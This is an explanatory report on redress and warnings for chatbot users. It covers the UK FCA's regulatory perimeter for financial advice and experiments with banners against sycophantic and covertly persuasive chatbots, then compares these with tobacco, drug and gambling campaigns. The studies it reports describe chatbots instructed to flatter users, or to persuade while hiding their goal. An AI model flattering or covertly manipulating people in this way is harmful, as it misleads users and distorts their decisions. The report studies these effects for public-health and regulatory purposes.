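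With the right figure, she could have avoided the tax. She could have given half the shares to her husband, and each could have sold half their holding before the tax year ended on 5 April and the rest afterwards. If neither had other gains and the share price held steady, their four allowances of £3,000 would have covered the whole £12,000. So the mistake cost her £2,160, plus any interest and penalty for paying late.

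If an authorised adviser recommended the sale, she first complains to the adviser's firm, which normally has eight weeks to reply. If the firm rejects her complaint or doesn't reply in time, she can go to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which is free for consumers. The ombudsman decides what is fair and can order the firm to put her in the position she would have been in with correct advice. If she accepts the decision, the firm must pay. If the firm has gone out of business, she can claim from the Financial Services Compensation Scheme, which covers up to £85,000 for bad investment advice.

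If she got the figure from a general-purpose chatbot, she can complain to the company that runs it, but she can't take the complaint to the ombudsman or claim from the compensation scheme. She could sue, though few people would take a large technology company to court over £2,160. She would have to show that the company owed her a duty and breached it, and that she would have sold the shares differently without the chatbot's figure. The company would probably point to its terms against treating the chatbot's answers as professional advice. Mills notes that consumer law may provide redress in some cases, but that the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, found in 2025 that the law's effectiveness can depend on context.

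Her position would be different again if she had used a chatbot provided by her bank or investment firm. According to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026), the FCA holds firms responsible for AI services that others supply to them. Two people could therefore get the same wrong answer from the same underlying model, but only the one using the firm's chatbot could go to the ombudsman. Charlotte Hill, a partner at the law firm Katten, said this distinction "may not be obvious to a consumer sitting in front of a screen".

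Some victims of crime also have stronger rights than she does. Since October 2024, UK banks have generally had to reimburse customers up to £85,000 when fraudsters trick them into sending a domestic bank transfer, with exceptions such as gross negligence. A customer probably won't recover £2,160 lost through a chatbot's mistake, though they may well recover the same amount if a criminal with a cloned voice tricked them into sending it.

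However, the ombudsman and the compensation scheme don't cover investments that merely perform badly, so a chatbot user whose sensible investment falls in value has lost no protection. Advisers also charge fees. If advice on the shares had cost £1,000, the fee would have used up nearly half of the tax saved, and for someone with a smaller gain it might have cost more than the mistake.

### The regulatory perimeter

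The difference in redress comes from the regulatory perimeter, the boundary between activities that require FCA authorisation and those that don't. A company is inside the perimeter if, by way of business, it carries out a specified activity, such as advising, on a specified product, such as a share or pension. The Treasury sets the boundary, and the FCA can recommend changes.

Regulated advice is a personal recommendation based on someone's circumstances, while guidance is information without such a recommendation. For example, explaining how pension transfers work is guidance, but telling a particular person to transfer their pension is advice.

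A chatbot can easily cross that line in conversation. But the FCA treats general-purpose chatbots as outside its remit because they aren't set up to help consumers with financial advice, while a tool deployed specifically for that purpose would probably fall within it. Gareth Fatchett challenged this view in August 2026 in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?*, which describes asking several widely available models for specific financial advice to test whether the FCA was right.

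The dispute is about whether the company's purpose matters or only what the chatbot does. The regulatory perimeter is meant to depend on the activity, whoever carries it out, and Mills says it could apply even to a dentist. On that principle, a personal recommendation to sell a share looks like advice even when it comes from a general-purpose chatbot. But the company didn't set out to advise anyone about shares, and the user asked for the recommendation, so it is unclear whether the company is advising "by way of business".

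Sheldon Mills, an FCA executive director, published his review in July 2026. He recommended that the FCA consider a review, within three to six months, of how people use general-purpose models for savings, investments, pensions, mortgages and debt, and what harm results. The FCA would then decide whether to amend its guidance, recommend a new boundary to the government or leave things as they are. He did not recommend bringing these models inside the FCA's regulatory perimeter. He suggested that the FCA ask in the longer term for stronger powers, including under the Designated Activities Regime, which can impose rules on a particular activity without requiring full authorisation.

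Much of the case for extending the regulatory perimeter is that chatbots increasingly influence financial decisions without the protections that apply to advisers. Another argument is fair competition. Regulated firms told the review that they can't give support as personal as a chatbot's. Under a scheme called targeted support, they can make recommendations to groups of customers with common characteristics, but a general-purpose model can respond to one person's income, debts and plans. International Adviser's *Industry welcomes proposed changes to regulatory perimeters in Mills Review* reports that the trade association PIMFA, whose members compete with chatbots, welcomed the review partly because it wants a level playing field.

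Mills also worries that if AI companies begin to earn referral fees or sell prominent placement to financial firms, the AI companies could have a reason to make their chatbots recommend one product over another. Such arrangements would be harder to change once companies depended on them.

The main argument against requiring AI companies to be authorised before their chatbots answer personal questions about money is that many people have no financial adviser. A chatbot that explains a pension statement clearly may help someone who would otherwise ignore it. If companies needed authorisation, they might refuse many of these questions, including easy ones their chatbots usually get right. Advisers must also learn about a client's circumstances before making a recommendation, a rule that doesn't suit a tool that takes quick questions from millions of people. Mills had not seen technology companies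 trying to make financial services a core business, and he considers the activity-based approach broadly sound.

Greg Davies, a behavioural finance specialist at the consultancy Oxford Risk, told International Adviser that giving everyone "a plausible-sounding chatbot" would not close the advice gap, because AI improves outcomes only if it is built around a genuine understanding of the client. His objection is stronger for decisions such as pension transfers, where a good answer depends on facts the user may not think to mention, than for simple factual questions.

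Full authorisation would do the most to close the redress gap, because it would normally give consumers access to the ombudsman. Clearer guidance would help companies understand their obligations, but the woman with the shares would still have no one to claim from unless the guidance also established that the chatbot had already been giving regulated advice.

### The FCA's response

The FCA has so far preferred to work within the existing rules. In April 2026 it welcomed the government's plan to bring AI chatbots under the Online Safety Act (Regulation Tomorrow, *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services*, 2026). The Act covers illegal content, including fraud, and content harmful to children, so it would not compensate anyone for a chatbot's error about a tax allowance. When the review came out in July, the FCA's chair, Ashley Alder, thanked Mills and defended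 the regulator's reliance on broad principles. By September, members of the House of Lords were challenging the FCA over whether to regulate platforms such as ChatGPT (Hughes, *FCA pressed by Lords over regulating ChatGPT*, 2026).

On 19 October Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, gave a fuller response in a speech, *Building the future of finance in the age of AI*. She said the FCA was working on six of the seven recommendations, according to EconoTimes, and asked providers of general-purpose AI for "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers" on financial information and advice. The FCA set no deadline. Three days later Sara Woodroffe, the FCA's head of consumer investments, said the regulator would not advocate legislative change on AI, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026).

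The government therefore looks unlikely to extend the perimeter soon, unless it acts without the FCA's encouragement. In the meantime the FCA is relying on a voluntary on-product warning. Such a warning could at least tell users that they can't go to the ombudsman, which the disclaimer "AI can make mistakes" doesn't do. But the companies would choose the wording, and the warning wouldn't give users a claim.

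### Comparison with the warnings about mental health

Financial losses are easier to establish than psychological ones. Anyone can compare the chatbot's figure with the published allowance and calculate the difference in tax, whereas even a complete transcript may not show whether a chatbot made someone's delusion worse. The existing compensation system also lets the FCA give users a more definite warning than health authorities can, which is that no user of a general-purpose chatbot has the protection that comes with regulated advice.

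The total amount people lose is unknown. The ombudsman can't take complaints about general-purpose chatbots, so its complaint figures won't measure how common the losses are. Some users also do better with a chatbot than they would alone, and a count of losses would leave them out.

Many users will take a long time to discover a mistake. A wrong allowance looks as convincing as the right one, and the woman in the example might hear nothing until the tax authority wrote to her years later. A pension mistake may go unnoticed until retirement, and someone who keeps too much money in cash on a chatbot's advice may never find out what it cost them. An adviser's customer has some protection against this delay, because the ombudsman generally accepts complaints within six years of the event or, if later, within three years of when the customer should have known there was a problem. The firm should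 also have kept records of the advice, whereas a chatbot user may have deleted the conversation by then.

Because users may get no sign that anything is wrong, a financial warning needs to reach them before they act. Checking an allowance on the government's website takes only a few minutes, so regulators can recommend it even when the evidence is limited. The same is true of the advice to phone 111 in a crisis. Paying for professional advice makes more sense when the decision is large or hard to reverse, such as a pension transfer.

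## Experiments with warnings shown to chatbot users

The strongest evidence on how chatbot users respond to warnings comes from experiments with banners, risk cards and short lessons. These experiments mostly test whether a warning works once it is shown to people, not whether it would reach them.

### Warnings about flattery

In the banner experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, people talked about a real quarrel with someone else to a version of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The researchers had instructed the model to treat whatever the person had done as reasonable, justified and morally acceptable. They tested three banners, each of which stayed above the chat for all eight turns. The basic banner stated that the chatbot was AI, not human. The sycophancy banner added, "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." The impact banner included the same warning and added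 that this behavior had been shown to harm people's relationships and well-being.

The table gives the effect size (d) of each banner compared with no banner, with 95% confidence intervals for the two outcomes about the quarrel itself.

| Outcome | Basic banner | Sycophancy banner | Impact banner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's integrity | No detectable change | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its competence | No detectable change | −0.11 | −0.11 |
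| Seeing it as objective | No detectable change | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | No detectable change | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Feeling understood and cared for | No detectable change | No detectable change | No detectable change |
| Belief in being right | −0.05 (−0.15 to +0.06) | −0.08 (−0.19 to +0.03) | −0.09 (−0.20 to +0.02) |
| Intention to make amends | +0.03 (−0.08 to +0.14) | +0.06 (−0.05 to +0.17) | −0.01 (−0.12 to +0.09) |

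Telling people that the chatbot was an AI had no measurable effect on any outcome. The two explicit banners made people slightly more sceptical of the chatbot and less inclined to return to it, so at least some of them must have read and believed the warning. But they felt just as understood as people who saw no banner, and the researchers could not show that the banners made them less sure they were right or more willing to apologise.

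That does not show that the banners had no effect. Improvements above the researchers' threshold of 0.15 remain possible for making amends under the sycophancy banner, and for the belief in being right under both explicit banners.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that a banner affects people's considered opinion of the chatbot, while flattery influences them by making them feel understood. No banner reduced that feeling. They cite earlier research in which flattery continued to influence people who had recognised it as insincere. Their explanation fits the results well, but the experiment did not test it.

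### Changing the chatbot instead

An earlier experiment suggests how much influence the banners had to counter. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 800 people talk about a real quarrel to either a sycophantic chatbot or one that disapproved of what they had done. On seven-point scales, people who talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves 1.03 points more in the right and were 0.49 points less willing to make amends than the other group.

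The two experiments can be roughly compared because the research teams overlap and the later experiment reused the instructions for the sycophantic chatbot and the questions about the quarrel. The confidence intervals that Cheng and colleagues report imply effect sizes of about 0.6 for participants' belief that they were right and 0.25 for making amends. The impact banner lowered the belief in being right by 0.09, about a seventh of the difference made by changing the chatbot. At the most favourable end of its confidence interval, the banner's effect would be a third of that difference.

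The comparison is less clear for making amends, because flattery had a smaller effect on it (0.25). The interval for the sycophancy banner ranges from no reduction in that effect to a reduction of two-thirds. An experiment designed to detect an effect of 0.15 could easily miss a banner that halved the harm, because half of 0.25 is less than 0.15.

The explicit banners did more to reduce the chatbot's appeal. By the same rough conversion, flattery raised people's likelihood of using the chatbot again by about 0.3, and the banners reversed a third to a half of that increase. A warning might therefore protect people by leading them to use a sycophantic chatbot less, even if it does little for them during a conversation. But neither experiment tracked whether people actually returned.

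All these fractions depend on what the sycophantic chatbot is compared with. Tappin, in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, points out that in one of the experiments the other chatbot was instructed to view the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Hardly anyone would choose to use a chatbot like that. Some of the difference between the two groups must therefore come from the scolding by one chatbot, and the rest from the flattery by the other. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral chatbot because participants often took neutral replies as approval. If scolding accounted for half of the difference, flattery alone would have an effect of about 0.3 on participants' belief that they were right, and the impact banner could have removed up to two-thirds of that effect.

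Ibrahim and colleagues did not test a non-sycophantic chatbot, so they can't show how far any banner moved people towards the views they would have held after balanced advice. A better experiment would randomly assign people to a flattering chatbot without a banner, a flattering chatbot with one, or a chatbot that asked about the other person's side of the quarrel. The evidence so far favours changing the chatbot over labelling it, but the size of the advantage is uncertain.

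Cheng and colleagues also tested whether labeling a reply as AI-written changes how people respond to it. They asked 801 people to imagine themselves in a dilemma and read a reply about it, telling some that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. People trusted the reply less and thought it was worse when they believed an AI had written it, but flattering replies swayed them just as much either way.

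### Warnings about hidden persuasion

Warnings have worked much better against chatbots that try to change people's political opinions. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 UK adults talk with a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. One group saw no label. Another saw a label marking the chatbot as AI-generated, on a card before the chat and a banner during it. The third group saw the same label and the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its goal.

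Without a label, the chatbot moved people's support for the policy by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale. With the AI label, it moved support by 13.1 points, and the researchers could rule out that the label changed the shift by more than 3.7 points in either direction. When people also saw the instructions, the shift fell to 6.3 points.

The AI label probably failed because participants already knew they were talking to a chatbot. At least 98% of every group knew this, including the group shown no label, and 29.5% of that group falsely remembered seeing one. Participants had also noticed the label, since 97.8% of those shown only the AI label recalled it correctly.

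The writer of a public advisory can't know what instructions a particular chatbot has received, but a general warning may be enough. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, ran two experiments with a total of 3,208 Americans. The warning explained that chatbots can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that someone can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may emphasise one side of an issue. In the second experiment, some participants also learned which way the chatbot would argue.

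Across both experiments, the warnings reduced the change in people's attitudes by 48% (confidence interval 37% to 60%). This was a reduction of only about 2 points on a 100-point scale, because the chatbots did not change attitudes much even without a warning. Knowing which way the chatbot would argue gave no detectable extra protection. The second experiment is less conclusive on its own, because the confidence interval for the general warning's effect just includes zero and about a tenth of participants dropped out after random assignment.

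A warning of a few sentences can halve the effect of a political argument but makes little difference to flattery. The subject of the conversation probably doesn't explain this, because warnings about sycophancy seem to fail in politics too. Ibrahim and colleagues cite Marvel and Ju (2026), *Inoculating citizens against sycophancy in large language models*, as showing that warning labels did not reduce the overconfidence that sycophantic chatbots cause in political discussions.

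A more likely reason is the opinion people return to when they discount what the chatbot told them. Orchinik and Rand had their chatbots argue against each participant's view, unless that view was near the middle of the scale, so someone who resisted could keep the opinion they already had. Someone who discounts a flattering chatbot also returns to their earlier opinion, but that opinion may well have been that the quarrel was the other person's fault. To do better, they would have to think of the other person's side themselves, because a warning banner doesn't supply it. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies were significantly less likely to mention the other person's perspective.

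Warnings about persuasion also have a drawback, because chatbots can persuade people of things that are true. Both pairs of researchers raise this problem. Orchinik and Rand give the example of talking people out of conspiracy theories, and leave it to future work to test whether their warning would weaken that persuasion too. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that people who saw the chatbot's instructions also judged the campaign's methods more harshly and favoured stronger penalties for it. That seems reasonable when a campaign has told its chatbot to hide its aim, but a health department that used a chatbot to encourage vaccination might face the same reaction.

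### Risk cards and short lessons

In an experiment with 500 US adults, Zhou and colleagues compared the line "AI can make mistakes" with much more detailed risk cards. Each card named a risk, gave an example of a bad reply and explained what was wrong with it. Some sets of cards also explained how chatbots work, for instance that they generate text from probabilities.

The cards lowered trust in chatbots for health information (d = −0.45) much more than the banners about flattery lowered trust in a chatbot people had just used. Cards about health risks lowered trust more than cards about general risks, although both used health examples. Explaining how chatbots work made no clear difference.

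The cards did not make people more confident in deciding when to rely on a chatbot, although the researchers had expected them to. Average confidence was 3.85 out of 5 with the cards and 3.97 without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Confidence rose only among people who already understood AI well, and it fell among those who least enjoy analytical thinking. These group differences are less certain than the main results because they come from a search through ten or more possible statistical interactions.

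The participants' written comments suggest why confidence did not rise. Many concluded that they should be careful and verify important information, but they rarely wrote what they would verify or how. The cards had left out efficacy information. One participant wrote that they were not very concerned about the risks for themselves but worried about them for other people, as the third-person effect would predict.

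After reading the cards, people were less inclined to prefer a chatbot to a search engine for medical questions (d = −0.29) and for help with living with an impairment (d = −0.30). For emotional companionship the preference barely changed (d = −0.07), and people favoured the chatbot whether or not they had seen the cards. The result might have been different if the researchers had compared the chatbot with a friend or a support group, since a search engine offers little companionship.

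Participants also gave these cards far more attention than they would give most advisories. Each card stayed on the screen for five seconds before they could respond, and they then had to rate its importance and say whether they already knew the information. After each set, they wrote a short reflection. They earned $6 for the study, which took 24 minutes on average. Someone who sees an advisory in a news feed can scroll past it in a second and isn't asked to think of an example from their own life. The fall in trust is therefore closer to what a good lesson could achieve than to what an advisory would.

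Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, gave Estonian pupils in their last year of school a text about how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it well. They read it for about four minutes on average, while a control group read only a general introduction. Both groups then worked on eight maths puzzles with advice from ChatGPT, which was wrong for four of them. The text did not reduce the pupils' over-reliance on the wrong advice.

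Pupils who had read the lesson accepted 48.7% of the wrong answers, compared with 55.9% in the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But they also rejected 36.8% of the correct answers, compared with 19.1% in the control group. Over the eight puzzles, the average pupil who read the lesson rejected about 0.3 more wrong answers and 0.7 more correct ones than the average pupil who didn't. The lesson seems to have made pupils warier of ChatGPT in general without helping them tell when it was wrong.

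With only 36 pupils in the analysis, these results are very uncertain and are compatible with anything from a large reduction in over-reliance to a moderate increase. The researchers also excluded five people who had read the lesson in under 30 seconds, which removed inattentive readers from one group only. Puppart and Aru mention earlier experiments in which short texts did help. In one, a warning that an AI performs worse on unfamiliar data reduced over-reliance, and in another, a five-minute text reduced both kinds of error.

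In the Estonian experiment, pupils who read the lesson relied on ChatGPT less, even when it was right. Ibrahim and colleagues cite the experiment for the idea that warnings may give people a false sense of understanding and so make them rely on AI more, but its results don't support this.

Longer and more active training looks more promising. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), about 15 minutes of role-playing as a language model being trained reduced people's susceptibility to persuasive AI. It also raised their AI literacy, but neither literacy nor trust explained the reduced susceptibility, so the mechanism is unclear. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), AI literacy training helped students better regulate their use of a language model during a science task. Schools could make time for such training, but a health authority can't expect the public to complete it.

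### Whether reminders can do harm

New York and California have required companion chatbots to remind users at intervals that they are not talking to a human. In a February 2026 opinion paper, Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, a media and technology researcher, argued that these reminders might not work and could do harm. Their universities explained the argument in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* and in Higley's (2026) interview in *Ask the expert*.

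People who form attachments to chatbots usually know that they are talking to software. Many confide in a chatbot because it is software and won't judge them or gossip about them at school or work. Confiding tends to strengthen attachment, so a reminder that the chatbot isn't human might encourage people to reveal more and become more dependent.

Reminding users that a chatbot isn't a person could also hurt them. Some users take comfort from a chatbot while feeling sad that it isn't a person, which researchers have called a "bittersweet paradox". Laestadius warns that pointing this out to an isolated person could make them feel even more alone. The two researchers fear that, in the most extreme case, a reminder that the companion can't be reached in this reality could contribute to suicidal thoughts. They point to a young person whose final message expressed a wish to join the chatbot, though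 the message isn't evidence that a reminder played any part in that wish.

Laestadius and Campos-Castillo don't oppose all reminders. They think the risk depends on the conversation, and that a reminder may do less harm during a casual chat than when someone is writing about loneliness. They want researchers to find out when a chatbot should send reminders.

The claim that people already know they are talking to a machine is well supported. UW-Milwaukee refers to several studies of people in relationships with chatbots, and nearly everyone in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment knew without a label. There is also some evidence that simply telling people has little effect. The basic banner that Ibrahim and colleagues tested did not detectably change how much people trusted the chatbot, how understood they felt or how likely they were to use it again. But the banner stayed on the screen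 and the participants were not selected for being attached to a chatbot, so the finding may not apply to people who are attached or to messages that interrupt an intimate conversation.

None of these experiments tested the more alarming claims, that reminders lead people to confide more or leave them lonelier or more distressed. None followed users of companion chatbots over weeks of reminders or tested messages suggesting a break.

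The argument is also in tension with itself. If users already know that the chatbot isn't human, a reminder gives them no new reason either to confide in it or to stop. A reminder could deepen attachment or cause distress only by bringing to mind something that people know but aren't thinking about. That is plausible for distress, since a lonely person may be trying not to think about the fact that the chatbot isn't human. It is less convincing for attachment, because a user who feels safe with a chatbot because it isn't human probably hasn't forgotten that fact.

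A trial could settle much of this by randomly assigning willing users of companion chatbots to no reminders, reminders at fixed times, or reminders that pause during emotional conversations. It would then track their loneliness, chatbot use and contact with other people for several months, with safeguards for anyone in crisis. Even with several thousand people, the trial would probably be too small to show an effect on suicide, so that risk would remain a matter of judgement.

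Whether users benefit from reminders that reduce chatbot use depends on what they do instead. Tappin describes an experiment in which talking with an older chatbot for 15 minutes reduced loneliness about as much as talking with an anonymous stranger online, while watching YouTube or sitting alone with one's thoughts did not. By that measure, people would be worse off if they replaced the chatbot with YouTube, but not if they replaced it with a conversation.

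### From banners to public advisories

In these experiments, people saw the warning at the start of a conversation or throughout it. People may see a public advisory weeks before they use a chatbot, or not at all. In the invented example from the first section, 30% of the people at risk noticed the advisory. If reading a warning halves a chatbot's influence and everyone else is unaffected, the average influence falls by only 15%. In the experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, the average shift would be about 10.7 points instead of 12.6. Even that reduction assumes that people still remember the advisory when they open the chatbot, which experiments with banners cannot test.

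The measured effects may also fade among people who do see a warning. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr expect that users could get used to a disclosure they see repeatedly, and Zhou and colleagues showed participants the cards only once. The experiments could also underestimate the benefit of a warning that puts people off at the start, because participants in a paid study have to finish the conversation. Outside a study, a person who reads that a campaign's chatbot is trying to persuade them can close the window.

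An advisory has advantages over a banner for some purposes. It can list warning signs for parents, give doctors a reason to ask about chatbots, and include a telephone number with an explanation of what will happen when someone calls. Its main advantage is that it usually recommends an action, such as phoning a crisis line or checking a tax allowance on the government's website. To follow the banners, people had to resist an influence while they were under it, which may be much harder. The banners' poor results against flattery are therefore a reason to doubt advice such as "remember that the chatbot tends to agree with you", but they are only weak evidence about whether people would follow advice to phone 111. None of these experiments measured whether anyone sought help.

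The participants in the banner experiments were adults from online research panels who talked to a chatbot about quarrels or politics. They were not selected for being suicidal, losing touch with reality or depending on a companion chatbot, although these are the people health authorities worry about most. Such people might respond more strongly to a warning because they have more at stake, or less strongly because the chatbot matters more to them.

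These results give authorities a reason to be careful about judging an advisory by surveying whether people trust chatbots less afterwards. The explicit banners that Ibrahim and colleagues tested lowered trust without reliably reducing the chatbot's influence, while the warnings about persuasion that Orchinik and Rand tested halved the chatbot's influence without significantly lowering trust in AI.

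## Trials of health and consumer warnings in other fields

The chatbot experiments mostly measured opinions and intentions within a single session. Researchers have studied warnings about smoking, drugs, gambling and fraud for much longer, and some have measured what people did weeks or months later.

### The average health campaign

Snyder and Hamilton (2000), in *U.S. health campaign effectiveness*, pooled 48 American health campaigns and found an average effect on behaviour of r = 0.09. A correlation (r) of 0 would mean that the campaigns had no connection with people's behaviour, and 1 would mean that they completely determined it. An r of 0.09 equals a d of about 0.18, just under what researchers call a small effect. They translate it as roughly 9% more people performing the behaviour after the campaign than before.

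That translation fits best when about half the population already does what the campaign recommends. The share might then rise from 45.5% to 54.5%, an increase of nine percentage points. If only about a tenth do it, the same r corresponds to a rise from 7.3% to 12.7%, or about five points. Much of what chatbot advisories recommend, such as phoning a crisis line, is rare, so the smaller increase is the better guide.

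The average effect also varies widely between behaviours. Seat-belt campaigns have an average r of 0.15 and dental campaigns 0.13, compared with 0.05 for smoking and 0.04 for sexual behaviour. Campaigns that publicise the enforcement of a law do better than those that don't, probably because a fine is a more immediate threat than an illness decades away. No law requires people to check a chatbot's answers or limit their time with a companion chatbot, so campaigns without enforcement are the fairer comparison. If a chatbot campaign did as well as the average smoking campaign, it would change the behaviour of three to five people in every hundred. An advisory that relied on news coverage instead of paid advertising would probably influence fewer.

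Later reviews are no more encouraging. *Proactive prevention*, an overview of efforts against chronic disease, reports moderate to strong evidence for some campaigns on tobacco, exercise and nutrition, but no evidence that campaigns on alcohol, obesity or mental health helped. *The impact of mass-media campaigns on physical activity*, a review of earlier reviews, concludes that campaigns can shift awareness and social norms, but need to be part of a larger programme to change behaviour.

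Results may also depend on how rigorous a study is. *Effective approaches to public engagement with global health topics* describes a 2014 review in which 26 of 32 studies of child-survival campaigns reported a change in behaviour. It also describes one of the most rigorous studies in the field, which found little evidence that a 20-month radio campaign in Burkina Faso changed behaviour. Local beliefs there may have been unusually hard to shift, so the contrast doesn't prove that weaker studies exaggerate, but it is a good reason to rely on randomised trials where they exist.

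### Warnings on cigarette packs

A cigarette pack is a good place for a warning because smokers pick it up each time they are about to smoke. *Effect of Pictorial Cigarette Pack Warnings on Changes in Smoking Behavior* (Brewer, Hall and colleagues, 2016) reports a trial of 2,149 adult smokers in California and North Carolina, who brought in their own cigarettes every week for four weeks. For a randomly chosen half, staff covered the top half of the front and back of each pack with a short text and a picture of a harm of smoking. The other half got one of the existing US text warnings on the side of the pack.

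During the trial, 40% of smokers given picture warnings tried to quit for at least a day, compared with 34% of those given text warnings. By the end, 5.7% of the first group and 3.8% of the second had not smoked for a week. The pictures therefore led about two more smokers in every hundred to stop for a week, but the confidence interval runs from 0.1 to 3.7, so the real benefit could be almost nothing or twice the estimate. The smokers reported their own behaviour, and nobody followed them after the fourth week to see how many relapsed.

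The pictures made people feel more fear and disgust, think about the warning more often and talk about it more with others, but did not make them think that smoking was more likely to harm them. A survey of perceived risk would have missed the effect, which is another reason not to judge a chatbot advisory by asking people how dangerous they think chatbots are.

The share of the text-only group who tried to quit also rose, from about 26% in the month before the trial to 34% during it. Brewer and colleagues suggest that the weekly questions may have made people think more about their smoking. Researchers without a comparison group could easily have attributed that rise to the warnings.

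People who volunteer for such a trial may be more interested in quitting than most smokers. Strong, Pierce and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Graphic Warning Labels on Cigarette Packs on US Smokers' Cognitions*, deliberately recruited daily smokers who were not ready to quit. For three months, 357 of them, in three groups, could buy cigarettes in packs with graphic Australian warnings, blank packs, or the usual US packs. The graphic packs made people think about quitting more often. But at the end, 5.5% of that group had not smoked for 30 days, compared with 4.7% of those with the usual packs, and every group had cut down by about two cigarettes a day.

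Only 16 people in the trial quit, so its results don't rule out a benefit as large as the one Brewer and colleagues found. Even so, someone who enjoys a companion chatbot and sees no reason to give it up is more like the smokers in this trial than like people already thinking of quitting.

In *Little Cigar and Cigarillo Graphic Health Warnings and Quitting Behaviors*, Goldstein, Jarman and colleagues (2025) report a trial that followed 1,029 adults for three weeks. They found that graphic warnings increased quitting behaviours compared with text warnings.

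Small percentage effects can be worthwhile. Brewer and colleagues cite an evaluation of Tips from Former Smokers, a US television campaign that raised the rate of quit attempts by 3.7 percentage points. That came to an estimated 1.64 million more attempts and 220,000 people who quit. Three months of advertising cost $54 million, or about $245 per person who quit.

### Whether fear needs a remedy

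The meta-analysis of 127 papers that Zhou and colleagues cite found that frightening messages work better with efficacy information. Researchers still disagree about how well frightening messages work in general. According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, opponents argue that fear provokes defensive reactions and helps only in very rare cases, while supporters argue that it improves attitudes, intentions and behaviour.

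The dispute continues partly because so few studies measure behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that fear generally had a favourable effect on attitudes and intentions. Only one study recorded whether people got vaccinated. It compared flipcharts about tetanus with and without a frightening message, and found no difference in uptake.

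The cigarette trial is evidence against the idea that frightening people without offering a remedy usually backfires. Brewer and colleagues omitted the number of the telephone quitline for smokers from their warnings because the tobacco industry had objected to it in court. The pictures still increased quitting, although the researchers think the number would have helped, since fear fades quickly unless people can act on it at once.

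A smoker frightened by a warning already knows not to light the cigarette, but a lonely person who reads that chatbots can deepen isolation has no such obvious next step. HIV prevention may be a closer parallel, because protecting oneself often requires another person's cooperation. HIV programmes that taught practical skills were among the most effective, and those that tried to frighten people were among the least.

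### The US anti-drug campaign

A well-funded campaign can also fail. The National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign used television, radio and other advertising to discourage young Americans from taking drugs, and encouraged parents to help, according to Westat, the research company that evaluated it. *Effects of the National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign on youths* (Hornik, Jacobsohn and colleagues, 2008) used four rounds of home interviews between 1999 and 2004, with 8,117 people aged 9 to 18 in the first round and 5,126 in the last.

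The evaluation of the federal antidrug media campaign found no significant effect on whether young people started using marijuana or whether existing users stopped, according to a GAO report quoted in Drug Policy Facts' *No Significant Effects from Exposure to Federal Antidrug Media Campaign*. In one round of interviews, young people who had seen more of the campaign were more likely to start using marijuana. Over the whole campaign, girls and children aged about 13 were also more likely to start if they had seen more of it.

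Drug Policy Facts' *Evaluation Shows Poor Results for ONDCP Youth Antidrug Media Campaign* reports that evaluators thought the campaign's advertisements might have given young people the impression that many others their age used marijuana. Chatbot advisories could have a similar problem. The American Psychological Association's advisory describes emotional support as one of the most common uses of chatbots, which a teenager might take to mean that confiding in one is normal.

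The evidence that the campaign backfired is weaker than the evidence that it failed. The evaluators did not randomly assign young people to see more or fewer advertisements, so the two groups may have differed in ways the evaluators could not adjust for. They also examined many subgroups, so a few unfavourable results could have arisen by chance. A later version of the campaign, which presented avoiding marijuana as a matter of independence and ambition, had no unfavourable results. Slater and colleagues linked it to lower marijuana uptake, although their study was also observational.

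### Gambling messages

From 2014 to 2021, British gambling companies mainly used the slogan "When the fun stops, stop", displayed on websites, in betting-shop windows and in television advertisements. The Senet Group, an industry body, ran the campaign. *When the Fun Stops, Stop*, an analysis of the campaign, notes that the group sometimes said the slogan meant people should pause and think, and sometimes said it meant they should stop gambling for the day. Independent researchers tested the slogan on people placing sports bets and playing online roulette, and found no credible sign that it protected them.

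Like "AI can make mistakes", the slogan is short and vague, and the industry that sells the product chose the words. Making a warning compulsory doesn't necessarily solve this problem. Newall, Walasek and colleagues (2022) argue that government-required labels on online casino games can become "sludge", meaning that their presentation makes it harder to choose wisely. For example, a British gambling machine may state that it has an average payout of 90%. Stating that it keeps 10% of all money bet conveys the same fact but sounds much less attractive. *House edge information and a volatility warning lead to reduced gambling expenditure* reports an experiment in which people gambled less after seeing the second kind of statement with a warning that it holds only in the long run.

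Warnings about a gambler's own losses also seem to work better than general ones. In *The impact of pop-up warning messages of losses on expenditure*, McGivern, Hussain and colleagues (2019) had 45 casual gamblers play a rigged roulette game with play money. People bet less after a message about how much they had spent, while a generic warning worked no better than a control message. This was a small pilot study, but the distinction matters for chatbots because a company could tell users how many hours they had spent with a companion that week, which a public advisory cannot do.

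Even a well-designed message stops few people in the middle of a gambling session. *Testing normative and self-appraisal feedback in an online slot-machine pop-up* used records of 1.6 million sessions on a real gambling site. Of the heavily involved gamblers who saw a simple pop-up, 0.67% stopped at once, compared with 1.39% of those who saw a fuller version that compared their play with other people's and corrected common false beliefs about gambling. The researchers did not randomly assign gamblers to the two versions, which went to different groups.

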